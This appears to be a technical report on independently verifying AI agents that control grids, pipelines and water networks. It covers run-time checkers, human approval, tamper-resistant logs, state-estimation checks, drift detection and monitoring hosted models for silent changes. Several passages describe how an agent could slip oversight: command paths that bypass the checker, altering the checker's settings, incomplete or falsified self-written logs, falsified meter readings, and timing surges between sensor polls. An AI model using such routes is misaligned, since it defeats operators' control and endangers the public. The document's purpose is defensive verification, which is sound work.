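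The paper is also unclear about which checker ran. The main text describes a limit that is typically 100% and a search for the nearest acceptable action, but the appendix gives a limit of 98% and describes a checker that replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing. The text still contains a note to replace two figures with images from a draft, which suggests that nobody reviewed it closely.

A check that looks only one step ahead can approve an action that causes trouble on the second or third step. Malik acknowledges this and cites overloads that spread after a delay as a reason to predict further ahead.

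The checker also used the same simulator that scored the runs. According to Grid2Op's documentation, forecasts use the last known grid layout and read demand and generation figures from files, so a preview can be wrong about demand. But the test could not reveal an error in the simulator's line data, because the error would affect both the preview and the score. Malik accepts that real use would need a fast and reliable substitute for the simulator, or conservative approximations.

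The two-level agent survived all twenty runs with a forced outage, but twenty runs are too few to support a guarantee. The result is still consistent with the agent failing after up to about 14% of such outages. Its peak loading of 85% is an average over runs, so one run could have exceeded 100%. In the runs without a forced outage, the agent with the checker averaged fewer than the full 200 steps, so at least one ended early.

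Malik also ran the agents on a 118-bus grid without retraining them. All four versions survived all 200 steps, even the plain agent with no checker, so this test gives no evidence that the checker improves survival. The plain agent's peak loading was 88% without the checker and 91% with it. The checker did help the two-level agent, lowering its peak loading from 98% to 87%.

### What a count of vetoes can show

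After an outage, the checker vetoed about one in seven of the plain agent's actions. Frequent vetoes may mean that the agent and the limits are poorly matched, as Malik interprets them, but the veto rate also depends on how strict the checker is. A strict checker will veto many actions even from a good agent, and one that passes everything will record no vetoes even from a bad agent.

With a log of each proposed action and the checker's prediction, a verifier can rerun the vetoed actions in a separate simulator and count how many would have broken a limit. The verifier should also compare the actions that passed with the measurements that followed. This comparison matters more because it can reveal violations that the checker missed.

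A record with no vetoes may mean that nothing has tested the checker. In Damare and colleagues' comparison of the two controllers, the neural network never triggered the switch in 100 runs on each of three microgrid setups. The runs with the dummy controller were much better evidence that the switch worked. A verifier can test a checker in simulation by connecting an agent built to break the limits.

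### What a verifier has to prove about the checker

Hobbs and colleagues argue that a checker is generally simpler to verify than the controller it supervises because it has no performance goals. It only has to detect an unacceptable pump schedule, not find a cheap one. A proof about the checker can cover every action that any agent might propose, so verifying the checker is no harder if the agent is a language model with billions of parameters. In principle, a proof of the checker's logic also still holds if the agent is replaced, but a margin based on measured errors may need checking again if the new agent chooses different kinds of action.

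Verification shifts from the agent to what the checker relies on, starting with its model of the plant. That model has to match the real plant, as it would in a proof about the agent. Accurate predictions during normal operation are weak evidence of a match, because *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, warns that small tracking errors do not prove a model valid. The verifier needs to compare the model's predictions with plant data from disturbances, when the model is most likely to be wrong.

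The checker's inputs need the same scrutiny. If the agent and the checker read the same faulty pressure sensor, the agent may propose a dangerous action and the checker may approve it. Giving the checker a separate sensor reduces this risk, as does comparing each reading with neighbouring ones. The data must also be recent. If a line's loading reaches the checker 30 seconds late, the checker is judging the action against grid conditions that may have changed. Even on separate computers, the agent and the checker can fail together if they share a power supply.

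The fallback must work from every state in which the checker might use it, and it must take effect early enough to keep the plant within its limits. The checker must also test at every step whether the plant can safely continue as it is, because inaction can be unsafe. If demand is rising and the agent sends no command, for example, a tank can run dry while a checker that examines only commands has nothing to reject. The checker also needs a deadline, with a proven response if the agent or the checker itself fails to answer in time.

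Finally, the verifier has to show that **no command path bypasses the checker**. An agent might also be able to reach the equipment through a maintenance account, the vendor's remote connection or, for a language model, another tool. It might also be able to change the checker's settings. Sha requires that faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the architecture software or the simple component. In practice, the equipment could accept commands only from the checker, and only the checker would hold the necessary credentials. A verifier can test this by sending a harmless command directly from the agent's computer and confirming that the equipment refuses it. Relays and safety instrumented systems should be as separate from the checker as they are from the controller.

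### Approval by a person

In advisory mode, the operator who approves each recommendation is also a run-time checker. The case for using a person is strong. An operator may know things that no database records, such as that a crew is working beside a line or that a pump sounded wrong that morning. Operators also tend to make different mistakes from software, whereas two programs that share a network model can fail together. A person can reject a recommendation that satisfies every written limit but makes no sense, and can answer for the decision afterwards. PJM's staff wanted an operator to verify every load-shedding plan even though their tests had succeeded.

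But a verifier can't prove that an operator will catch a bad recommendation. Sha includes human operators among the components that nobody can verify, and argues for systems that stay safe whatever the operators do. His example is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The patient may press the button at any time, so the pump has to prevent an overdose.

Time is often the main obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues recount a 2016 incident in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor noticed and radioed three times for him to recover. An automatic system pulled the aircraft up at about the time of the third call. The incident shows that someone can notice a problem in time and still be unable to stop it, but it is weak evidence of how fast an alert operator reacts,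 because it is a single case and the pilot was unconscious.

A control agent that acts every five seconds makes 720 proposals an hour. If an operator needs 30 seconds to consider each one, approving them all would take six operators with no other duties.

Even with enough time, people tend to trust an aid that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with reliable instruments. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. The researchers found similar errors among professional pilots in a related study.

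These were flight simulations, and trained grid operators may do better. But a reliable aid, a heavy workload and rare failures all encourage over-reliance, and a control room with a good agent would have all three. As the agent improves, operators will also get less practice at catching its mistakes.

Supporters of human approval reply that operators needn't approve each action. They could approve tomorrow's pump schedule, or the range within which the agent may act for the next hour, and leave individual actions to a software checker. This seems the best use of their judgement, because they have time to think and may know more than the software about what they are approving. Supporters also suggest that operators write their own plan before seeing the agent's. That should reduce over-reliance, but it also loses most of the labour saving that the agent was supposed to provide.

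The software checker could also send operators only the actions it flags as doubtful. This would reduce their workload, but they would never see an action that the checker wrongly classified as safe.

A company that relies on human approval can at least measure how well that approval works. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test the screeners, and a control room could insert bad recommendations in the same way. By the 3/n rule, an operator would have to catch about 60 bad recommendations in a row to show a miss rate below 5%. The software would have to keep each inserted recommendation from reaching the equipment, in case the operator approves it.

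## Independent measurements and records of what the agent did

Proofs, tests and run-time checks concern what an agent will or may do. To establish what it did, an outsider has to reconstruct the state of the plant, the inputs the agent received, the action it proposed, the action that reached the equipment, and the limit in force at the time.

The limit that applies to a measurement is easy to overlook. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the upper voltage limit on the 400 kV network was 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. A reading of 430 kV could therefore be a violation in Portugal but not in Spain. The panel, which ENTSO-E set up to investigate the blackout, traced the collapse to voltage control and generator disconnections, not to an AI agent. Its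 work still shows how hard it is to reconstruct events from other companies' records.

### What the record should contain

| To reconstruct | Fields | Best writer |
|---|---|---|
| State of the plant | Readings with quality flags; positions of switches, valves and pumps | Field devices and separate sensors |
| The agent's inputs | Every value or text as the agent received it, with its age | The gateway that feeds the agent |
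| The proposed action | Device and exact value; versions of the model and its software; random seed | The run-time checker |
| The executed action | Command sent; any change by the checker or an operator; the device's acknowledgement | The SCADA server and the device |
| The limit in force | Value, source, version and period of validity | Whoever sets the limit |
| All of these | Time, clock source and likely clock error; identity of the agent or person; a number linking related entries | Each writer |

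The last column matters because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes each record.

A log can easily leave out the exact value of each action. The internet standards body IETF (2026) drafted a minimum list of log fields for software agents, including the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the action requested and the time. Zhao points out that the newer draft that replaced it still doesn't require the values that determine an action's effect. A log could meet that minimum by recording that the agent changed a set-point, without recording the new value, such as 68 bar. An international standard for such logs, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system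 logging*, was still a final draft in September 2026.

The agent also needs an account that no person uses. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a mail server records four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's own log lists three. People can also use the account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. The same problem would arise in a control room if an operator opened a valve while logged in as the agent.

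Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. In the Iberian blackout, power plants in Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16 and plants in several other provinces about a second later. Two recorders whose clocks differed by two seconds could show these losses in the wrong order. The panel could not establish the exact sequence of many events because some data lacked accurate enough time stamps, according to its report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026). The order matters even more with an agent, because a command sent after the pressure rose cannot have caused the rise.

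### Surges between two readings

The operator's SCADA data is the obvious evidence, but SCADA usually polls each sensor at intervals. Suppose a pipeline's pressure stays above its limit for 8 seconds and SCADA polls the sensor every 30 seconds. If the surge is equally likely to start at any point between polls, the chance that a poll catches it is:

P(caught) = 8/30 ≈ 27%

The data would miss nearly three in four such surges. Ten such surges would produce two or three high readings on average, with a 4.5% chance of producing none. When a poll catches a surge, the reading is rarely the peak. The readings also don't show how long the surge lasted, since one high reading between two normal ones could come from a surge of less than a second or of almost a minute.

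The calculation also assumes that the timing of surges is unrelated to the timing of polls. If an agent always starts a pump on the minute and the surge follows 10 to 18 seconds later, a system that polls on the minute and half-minute will never record it. An agent trained on polled data might learn to start pumps at such times, because training would not penalize surges between readings.

Polling every 8 seconds would catch every 8-second surge, but slow radio links to remote sites may not allow it. A cheaper remedy is an instrument that stores the highest and lowest values since the last poll. Fault recorders sample much faster. NERC's *PRC-028-1*, a standard for wind, solar and battery plants, requires at least 64 samples per cycle, or 3,840 a second on a 60 Hz grid. But these recorders save data only when triggered by an event such as overvoltage or overcurrent. If an agent broke an operating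 limit without reaching the trigger level, there would be no fast recording of it.

### Sensors the operator doesn't control

A verifier can fill some of these gaps with separate instruments. On a grid, a phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures voltage and current at one point, typically 30 to 60 times a second, and timestamps each value using satellite time. It calculates each value from a short stretch of the waveform, so a sudden change can affect neighboring values. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that a PMU recorded 435.4 kV when one Spanish substation disconnected, but the panel noted that the lost generation might already have affected that value. So the reading alone can't show how high the voltage was before the disconnection.

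On a pipeline, a battery-powered logger can record pressure many times a second. Its location matters because pressure waves reflect from closed valves and weaken as they travel, so the highest pressure may occur kilometres from the pumping station.

Water companies use online analysers for chlorine and turbidity, but these drift and get dirty, and a blocked sample line can leave an analyser measuring the same stagnant water for hours. Laboratory samples are a good check on the analyser but often miss short violations. One sample a day, taken at a random time, has a 17% chance of falling within a four-hour drop in chlorine. A technician who always comes at nine in the morning will never catch a drop that happens only at night. The verifier should therefore choose the sampling times and places and keep them secret.

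A second instrument doesn't always give independent evidence. Two gauges on the same connection to a pipe both fail if the connection blocks, and a technician who calibrates both against a faulty reference makes both wrong. Ideally, the verifier would own or seal the second sensor, calibrate it, and collect its data over a separate link. Nobody can afford this everywhere, so the verifier has to put these sensors where the plant runs closest to its limits.

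Useful evidence sometimes comes from companies outside the control system. Spanish grid operators had little direct data on small rooftop solar systems. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, data from two manufacturers of inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, showed that rooftop systems had disconnected as transmission voltage rose.

### Checking readings against physics

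Physical laws restrict which combinations of readings are possible. Grid operators use this in state estimation, which finds the state of the network that best fits all the readings:

minimise J = Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is the value the network equations give for that meter in state x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. The residual is the difference zᵢ − hᵢ(x) after the fit. If J is larger than ordinary meter errors would explain, a reading or the network model is wrong.

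Suppose line A brings power into a substation and lines B and C carry it away. Ignoring losses, A = B + C. The meters read 100, 62 and 50 MW, each with a typical error of 2 MW. The best fit is 104, 58 and 46 MW, which gives J = 12. With three accurate meters, J would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test detects an error. But all three residuals are 4 MW in size, so the test can't identify the faulty meter. Suppose a fourth meter, at the far end of line B, reads 50 MW. The meter that reads 62 MW now has the largest residual, 7.2 MW, and the other three readings agree exactly, so the 62 MW reading is identified as the faulty one.

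Coordinated falsification can pass this test. Suppose line B has a limit of 55 MW, and the true flows on A, B and C are 110, 60 and 50 MW. Someone who subtracts 10 MW from the readings on A and at both ends of B produces a set that balances perfectly, with J = 0 and no visible violation. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that this works on whole grids. In a simplified linear model, where H is the matrix that links the state to the readings, a falsifier can add Hc to the readings for any change c in the state. The estimate x̂ then shifts by c and the residuals don't change:

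(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Anyone falsifying meter readings has to know the network and control every affected meter. An outside attacker may find that difficult, but the operator already does both.

If the verifier controls the meter at the far end of B, that meter still reads 60 MW and J rises to 15, well above the 5% threshold for four meters (5.99). However, the verifier's meter now has the largest residual, because the false readings outnumber it and pull the estimate toward them. An automatic routine that discards the reading with the largest residual would remove the only correct reading for line B. The verifier therefore has to give its own meters more weight than the others.

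For pipelines and water networks, the basic check is a mass balance:

imbalance = inflow − outflow − change in stored volume

Meter accuracy limits what the balance can detect. On a pipeline carrying 1,000 m³ an hour, meters accurate to 0.5% at each end can produce an imbalance of up to 10 m³ an hour when nothing is wrong. Averaging over a week reduces random errors, but not the error from a meter that always reads low.

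A waterworks can do a similar calculation for chlorine. Dosing 10,000 m³ of water at 1 mg/l takes 10 kg. If the stock of chlorine fell by only 6 kg, the average dose was 0.6 mg/l, whatever the log shows. But the daily total would still look right if the agent stopped dosing for four hours and overdosed for the other twenty.

A mass balance reveals almost nothing about a brief surge, because the extra pressure barely changes the volume of liquid in the pipe. Another law is more useful. When a valve stops the flow quickly, the pressure rises by about:

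Δp = ρcΔv

Here ρ is the liquid's density, c is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δv is the change in flow speed. For oil with a density of 850 kg/m³ and a wave speed of 1,000 m/s, stopping a flow of 1 m/s raises the pressure by 8.5 bar. If the pipeline was at 69 bar, the surge would have reached about 77.5 bar, above the 77 bar ceiling in the earlier pipeline example. The formula applies only if the valve closes before the wave travels to the other end and back, which takes 20 seconds on a 10 km pipe. A log of valve movements can thus be evidence of a surge that no pressure sensor recorded.

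### Making a log hard to rewrite

Measurements are useful in a dispute only if nobody has changed them since. A hash chain gives each log entry a short code that depends on both the entry and the previous code:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the entry, H is a cryptographic hash function and ‖ means joining the two. Changing entry 500 changes its code and every code after it. But an operator that holds the whole log can change the entry and recalculate those codes in seconds. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust the operator when an append-only log is kept inside the operator's systems.

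The operator can remove much of that need for trust by sending the latest code to an outside party at regular intervals. A trusted timestamping service can also sign the code along with the time it was received. If the operator sends the code every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry without detection. The timestamp proves that the log existed by then, but not that an event happened at the time recorded in the log. The code can't restore a deleted file, so the outside party should also hold encrypted copies of the records.

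A hash chain does not make log entries accurate. If a sensor wrongly reads 66 bar, the chain preserves the wrong figure. The chain also doesn't reveal an action that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a logging system of this kind, lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running software agents and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the agent's record. Human and AI reviewers read some of these records after the researchers had altered them, and even the best reviewer noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao reports that in the same work, a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a separate log flagged all 28.

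Control agents have an advantage here because the equipment can keep the second log. A verifier can compare the agent's log with the equipment's log of the commands it received, and look for commands that appear in only one. If every command has to pass through the run-time checker, the checker's log should be complete.

Zhao's independent records come from a mail server and an authorisation server run by other teams in the same company. These records may be enough to catch an agent that misreports its actions, but catching a company that wants to hide those actions requires at least some records from outside the company.

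Incomplete records also make compliance harder to establish than a violation. Under Zhao's rules, one well-documented violation is enough to disprove a claim of compliance, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every action in the period. When a necessary record is missing, the verdict is "undecidable", not "violation". This is fair to an operator whose disk failed, but it gives an operator with something to hide a reason to lose data. A verifier should therefore report the undecidable hours separately and compare them with what the plant was doing at the time.

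### What caused the violation

Suppose a separate recorder shows 73 bar on a pipeline with a limit of 70 bar. Four comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Comparison | A difference points to |
|---|---|
| The agent's pressure input and the separate recorder | A sensor or data fault |
| The limit in the agent's settings and the limit in force | A wrong or outdated limit |
| The proposed and executed commands | A human override, the checker or a communication fault |
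| The executed command and the equipment's response | An equipment fault |

If there are no differences, the agent is the most likely cause. If there are differences, the verifier can replay the decision by feeding the logged inputs to the same version of the agent. The agent should produce the logged proposal. If it doesn't, the log, the version or the replay is wrong.

The verifier then changes one input at a time. Suppose the agent's sensor read 66 bar when the pressure was 73 bar, and the agent sped up a pump. The verifier replays the decision with an input of 73 bar. If the agent now slows the pump, the false reading explains the decision. If it still speeds up the pump, it would have made the same mistake with a working sensor. The same method can test whether a wrong limit explains a decision. Replay can't establish who was responsible, because a well-designed agent might have been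 expected to notice, for example, that a sensor had been stuck for an hour.

When a human overrides the agent, the verifier should also simulate the agent's original proposal, starting from the plant's state just before the override. Sometimes this shows that the operator prevented a violation. In advisory mode, the log should also contain the exact value the operator approved, so that an agent can't get approval for 66 bar and then send 68. Similarly, the IETF draft states that a click in a software agent's own interface isn't authorisation unless a separate server confirms it.

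Replay works best for a neural network with frozen weights. It is less reliable for an optimiser with a time limit, because a faster computer may get further and return a different answer. A language model's answers vary between runs, so one replay is not enough. If the model proposes a dangerous action in 5% of runs on the same inputs, the verifier needs 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the replays show how often the model would propose the action but don't explain why it did so that day. Logging the random seed helps if the verifier runs the model on its own computers, but a hosted model may give different answers even with the same seed.

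Replay may also become impossible once the vendor withdraws the model. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, write that investigators may need the same model version and runtime environment as in the incident. They report that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default. Collecting the data on the Iberian blackout took five months, according to the news agency Lusa (2025), so logs kept under a 30-day policy could have been deleted before investigators collected them. The operator would need to keep its own logs and, before installation, have the vendor place a copy of the model with a third party. Without the model, an investigator may still have its written reasoning, but Ezell and colleagues warn that this doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

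### Confidentiality and outside access

Companies have good reasons to withhold this data. It could help an attacker, and detailed pump schedules may reveal what a company pays for electricity. Some operators also have legal duties of confidentiality. ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to the Spanish government, reported that Spanish companies had cited such duties when the association's panel asked for data, even though the panel had a legal mandate to investigate.

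The panel eventually made around 150 formal requests, Lusa reports. Data from Portugal and France arrived on time, but some Spanish data was still missing, according to the panel's final report, quoted in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The owners of certain power plants said they had no fault recordings, so the panel couldn't determine why those plants had disconnected. An outsider has little way to tell whether a recording never existed or the owner would rather not share it. If owners regularly lodged hash codes of their recordings, the codes would show which recordings existed before anyone knew there would be an investigation.

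Secrecy justifies limiting who sees the data and how much they see, but it doesn't justify refusing all outside access. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that encrypts log entries by default and can reveal a single entry with proof that it belongs to the original log. A verifier could examine the ten minutes around a surge without receiving the whole network model. The verifier has to choose which entries to open, because an operator could leave out the ones that matter.

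The panel also recommended a permanent data-sharing framework, so that legal negotiations don't delay the next investigation, and joint drills to ensure that companies can supply standard data within 24 hours of a major event. These recommendations are voluntary. The best time to agree on access to a control agent's records is before the agent enters closed-loop mode, when the operator still needs approval and nobody yet knows whose records will reflect badly on them.

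## Repeating the checks when the agent, the plant or the limits change

A verification result applies to one version of an agent, on one plant, under one set of limits and over a stated input domain. If any of these changes, the result may still be correct for the system that was checked, but that system is no longer the one running.

Many changes are easy to detect with file hashes. When the verifier finishes, they can record a hash of every file that defines the system: the agent's weights, prompt and list of tools, the table of limits, and the network model. If the operator recalculates the hashes each day and sends them to the verifier, a mismatch shows that a file has changed. Hashes can't reveal a new pump that nobody added to the network model, or a change on a vendor's server.

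### What each change invalidates

| Trigger | Proof | Simulation tests | Run-time checker | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Redo | Redo, with new hidden cases | Logic stands; measure prediction errors again | Describe the old version only |
| Vendor's model update | Redo, if there was one | Redo | As for retraining | Describe the old version; the date of the change may be unknown |
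| Changed prompt or tool | Usually none to redo | Redo | Stands for a new prompt; for a new tool, test for a bypass | Describe the old setup only |
| New equipment | Redo with a new plant model | Redo in an updated simulator | Update the model; test the fallback again | Describe the old plant; add the new device's log |
| Different network layout | Stands only for layouts it covered | Stand only for layouts tested | Update the model; test the fallback again | Useful if they include switch positions |
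| Revised limit | Stands if the proven worst case meets the new limit | Rescore or rerun | Change the limit; test that it took effect | Measurements stand; rescore them |
| Drift in conditions | Stands inside its input domain | Add cases and update their weights | Measure prediction errors again | Recent ones count for more |

A revised limit can be the easiest change to deal with. The two-neuron controller in the earlier example never requests more than 70 MW, so a proof of that maximum is still enough if the limit falls from 72 to 71 MW. The verifier can also rescore saved simulation runs against the new limit, provided that the agent doesn't use the limit as an input. An optimiser does use it, and will run the plant closer to the edge of its safe range when someone relaxes the limit, so the verifier has to run those simulations again.

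Some evidence takes much longer to renew than other evidence. For a small neural network, a proof can be among the quickest to repeat, since Giraud and colleagues allowed at most 300 seconds for each of their searches. Shadow running and live use are the slowest because they happen in real time. If a vendor retrains an agent every month, the count of live days restarts each time, so no version ever has more than about 30 days of live evidence. Thirty days without a failure are consistent with failures on up to 9.5% of days.

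These triggers are technical. Legal rules, such as the configuration-change requirements in NERC's cybersecurity standards and "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, have their own tests, and a change too small to meet those tests can still invalidate a proof.

### Detecting drift

Conditions also change when nobody has touched the software, as pipes roughen, summers get hotter and new customers connect. Some of these changes are easy to catch. If a proof covers demand from 60% to 100% of nominal, a run-time checker can raise an alarm as soon as demand reaches 101%. Gradual change inside the input domain is harder to notice because each day looks normal.

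CISA mentions statistical process control as a way to find unusual outputs. One simple method of this kind is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small errors until they are too large to be chance:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + zᵢ − k), with an alarm when Sᵢ > h

Here zᵢ is the error on day i divided by the standard deviation of the errors when everything was working, and h is the alarm threshold. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the chart should detect.

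Suppose a small water utility's agent predicts how low its main tank will fall each day. When the verifier approved the agent, the prediction errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. From day 3, a new housing estate makes the tank fall about 0.2 m lower than predicted. This shift is one standard deviation, so k = 0.5.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
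| Shortfall (m) | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| z | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

With h = 4 the alarm sounds on day 9, and with h = 5 on day 10. No single day's error reaches two standard deviations.

A lower threshold detects the shift sooner but produces more false alarms. The figures in the next table are for a utility that also runs a matching sum for errors in the other direction. Those for h = 5 come from JMP, a maker of statistics software, and the others come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.

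| Threshold h | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a 0.2 m shift |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 169 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 465 | 10.4 |
| 8 | about 9,600 | 16.3 |

Each step up in h adds about two days of delay but nearly triples the time between false alarms. A fairly high threshold therefore makes sense if the tank can tolerate running lower than expected for two weeks. If it can't, the utility has to accept six false alarms a year. The verifier should help choose h, because the operator deals with the false alarms and so has a reason to set it too high.

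An alarm triggered only by single errors above three standard deviations does worse here. By JMP's figures, it gives a false alarm every 370 days and takes 44 days to detect the same shift. It is slightly faster than CUSUM for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so it makes sense to run both. Neither detects very small shifts quickly. With h = 5, CUSUM takes 139 days on average to detect that the tank is falling 5 cm lower.

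These averages assume that one day's error is unrelated to the next. A hot week breaks that assumption and causes extra false alarms. The alarm also doesn't identify the cause, which could be the housing estate, a leak or a faulty level sensor. If the utility keeps retraining the prediction model on recent data, the errors may stay small while the tank gets steadily closer to empty. A second chart should therefore track the margin to the limit.

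Someone also has to decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. For the tank, the fallback could be the old pump schedule.

### Freezing the agent, approving changes in advance or checking continuously

The simplest arrangement is a **frozen model**, in which the utility installs one version and nobody retrains it. Its great advantage is that every month of operation adds to the evidence about the same agent, and a hash shows that the agent hasn't changed. But the plant can still change. The agent's savings may shrink as conditions move away from its training data, and new equipment still requires new tests.

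Under the second arrangement, a reviewer approves a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for some medical devices that contain AI. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer's plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The December 2024 edition of this guidance covers both automatic and manual model updates. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) explains that the FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific modifications in the plan.

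The statute behind these plans, the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, has two requirements worth copying. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't win approval for a poor product by promising to improve it. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, the comparison must use the version the FDA originally authorised, not one changed under a plan.

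A control agent needs a similar fixed reference. Suppose the check allows each update to let the tank fall 5 cm closer to its minimum level than the previous version did. Ten updates could each pass and together remove half a metre of margin. Comparing each update with the version that the verifier first approved would prevent this.

For the water utility, a plan might allow retraining on new demand data but no change to the agent's inputs, outputs or limits. Each new version would have to pass a hidden set of simulated emergencies and keep the original margin, or the utility would go back to the previous version. Such a plan lets the reviewer examine the method carefully once, before there is any pressure to install an update. But it covers only changes that someone foresaw, so a switch to a different type of model would still need a full review.

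**Continuous re-verification** runs a set of automated tests on every new version of the agent and repeats them every night on the current version. This suits agents that change often, and it can catch changes that nobody reported. However, the tests have to be quick, so they can't include months of shadow running. Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck. The verifier also has to keep supplying new hidden cases.

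Cost probably decides the matter for a small utility, because testing an agent for 20,000 customers takes almost as much work as testing one for two million. Suppose the agent saves €40,000 a year in electricity and a full independent verification costs €20,000. The other figures here are also invented, but the proportions seem plausible:

| Arrangement | Extra cost in the first year | Extra cost in later years |
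|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | €0, or €20,000 if the plant changes | The same |
| Quarterly retraining, full verification each time | €80,000 | €80,000 |
| Quarterly retraining under an approved plan | €22,000 (€10,000 for the plan, €3,000 per check) | €12,000 |
| Continuous re-verification | €70,000 (€50,000 to build, €20,000 to run) | €20,000 |

On these figures, full verification of every quarterly update costs twice what the agent saves. Quarterly retraining under a plan is affordable, but it pays only if it adds more than €12,000 a year to the savings. Retraining once a year would lower that threshold to €3,000. A small utility would probably do best to freeze the agent, watch for drift and retrain yearly under a plan. Continuous re-verification makes more sense for a large operator, or for a group of small ones that share the test software, though each member of the group would still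 need a model of its own network.

### Agents built on a model that a vendor hosts

All three arrangements assume that the operator knows which version is running. An agent built on a hosted language model sends its inputs to the vendor's servers and gets text back. Vendors often sell access under a name that suggests a fixed version, but the customer can't inspect the weights to confirm that the model hasn't changed.

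Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which by the 3/n rule is still consistent with up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. The researchers detected the changes statistically and had no independent record to confirm them. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

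Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Choosing an open-weight model therefore doesn't rule out such changes if someone else hosts it.

A model's behaviour can also change without the vendor intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in its serving systems that degraded answers for weeks. A contract that fixes the model version would not have prevented them. One fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, starting at about 0.8% of requests and reaching 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. At the initial rate, an outside monitor sending one request an hour would have had only an 18% chance per day of reaching a wrong server, and one odd answer would have been easy to miss.

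The 2025 method checks a model for changes by sending it the single letter "x" and reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible first tokens (words or word fragments) of its reply. These probabilities vary between requests, so the test compares their averages over time. It could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. But only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities.

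*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. At the lowest randomness setting, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the answer varies. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, so that one answer dominates. With a perfect tie, three requests return the same token by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One host's public changelog confirmed that the host had caused one of these changes by redirecting a model's name to an entirely different model. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

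Neither test shows what changed or whether the change matters for pump control. *You've Changed (2025)* proposes comparing features of longer texts, such as word counts, which has the same limitation. A utility should therefore add its own test by sending the model the same 100 or so control situations every night and comparing its commands with those the verified version gave. These requests should look like live traffic, because otherwise the vendor could answer them with the old model.

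Contract terms can cover some of what monitoring can't. CISA suggests requiring vendors to disclose where they host models and to report signs that the AI may act inappropriately. It also suggests that operators control when AI features are on, and ask whether the product can run on their premises. For re-verification, the contract should also provide for:

- a dated version whose weights, hidden instructions and settings the vendor won't alter
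- notice of any replacement, with both versions available for long enough to repeat the tests
- prompt notice of serving faults and of changes to the serving hardware or software
- access to token probabilities for monitoring

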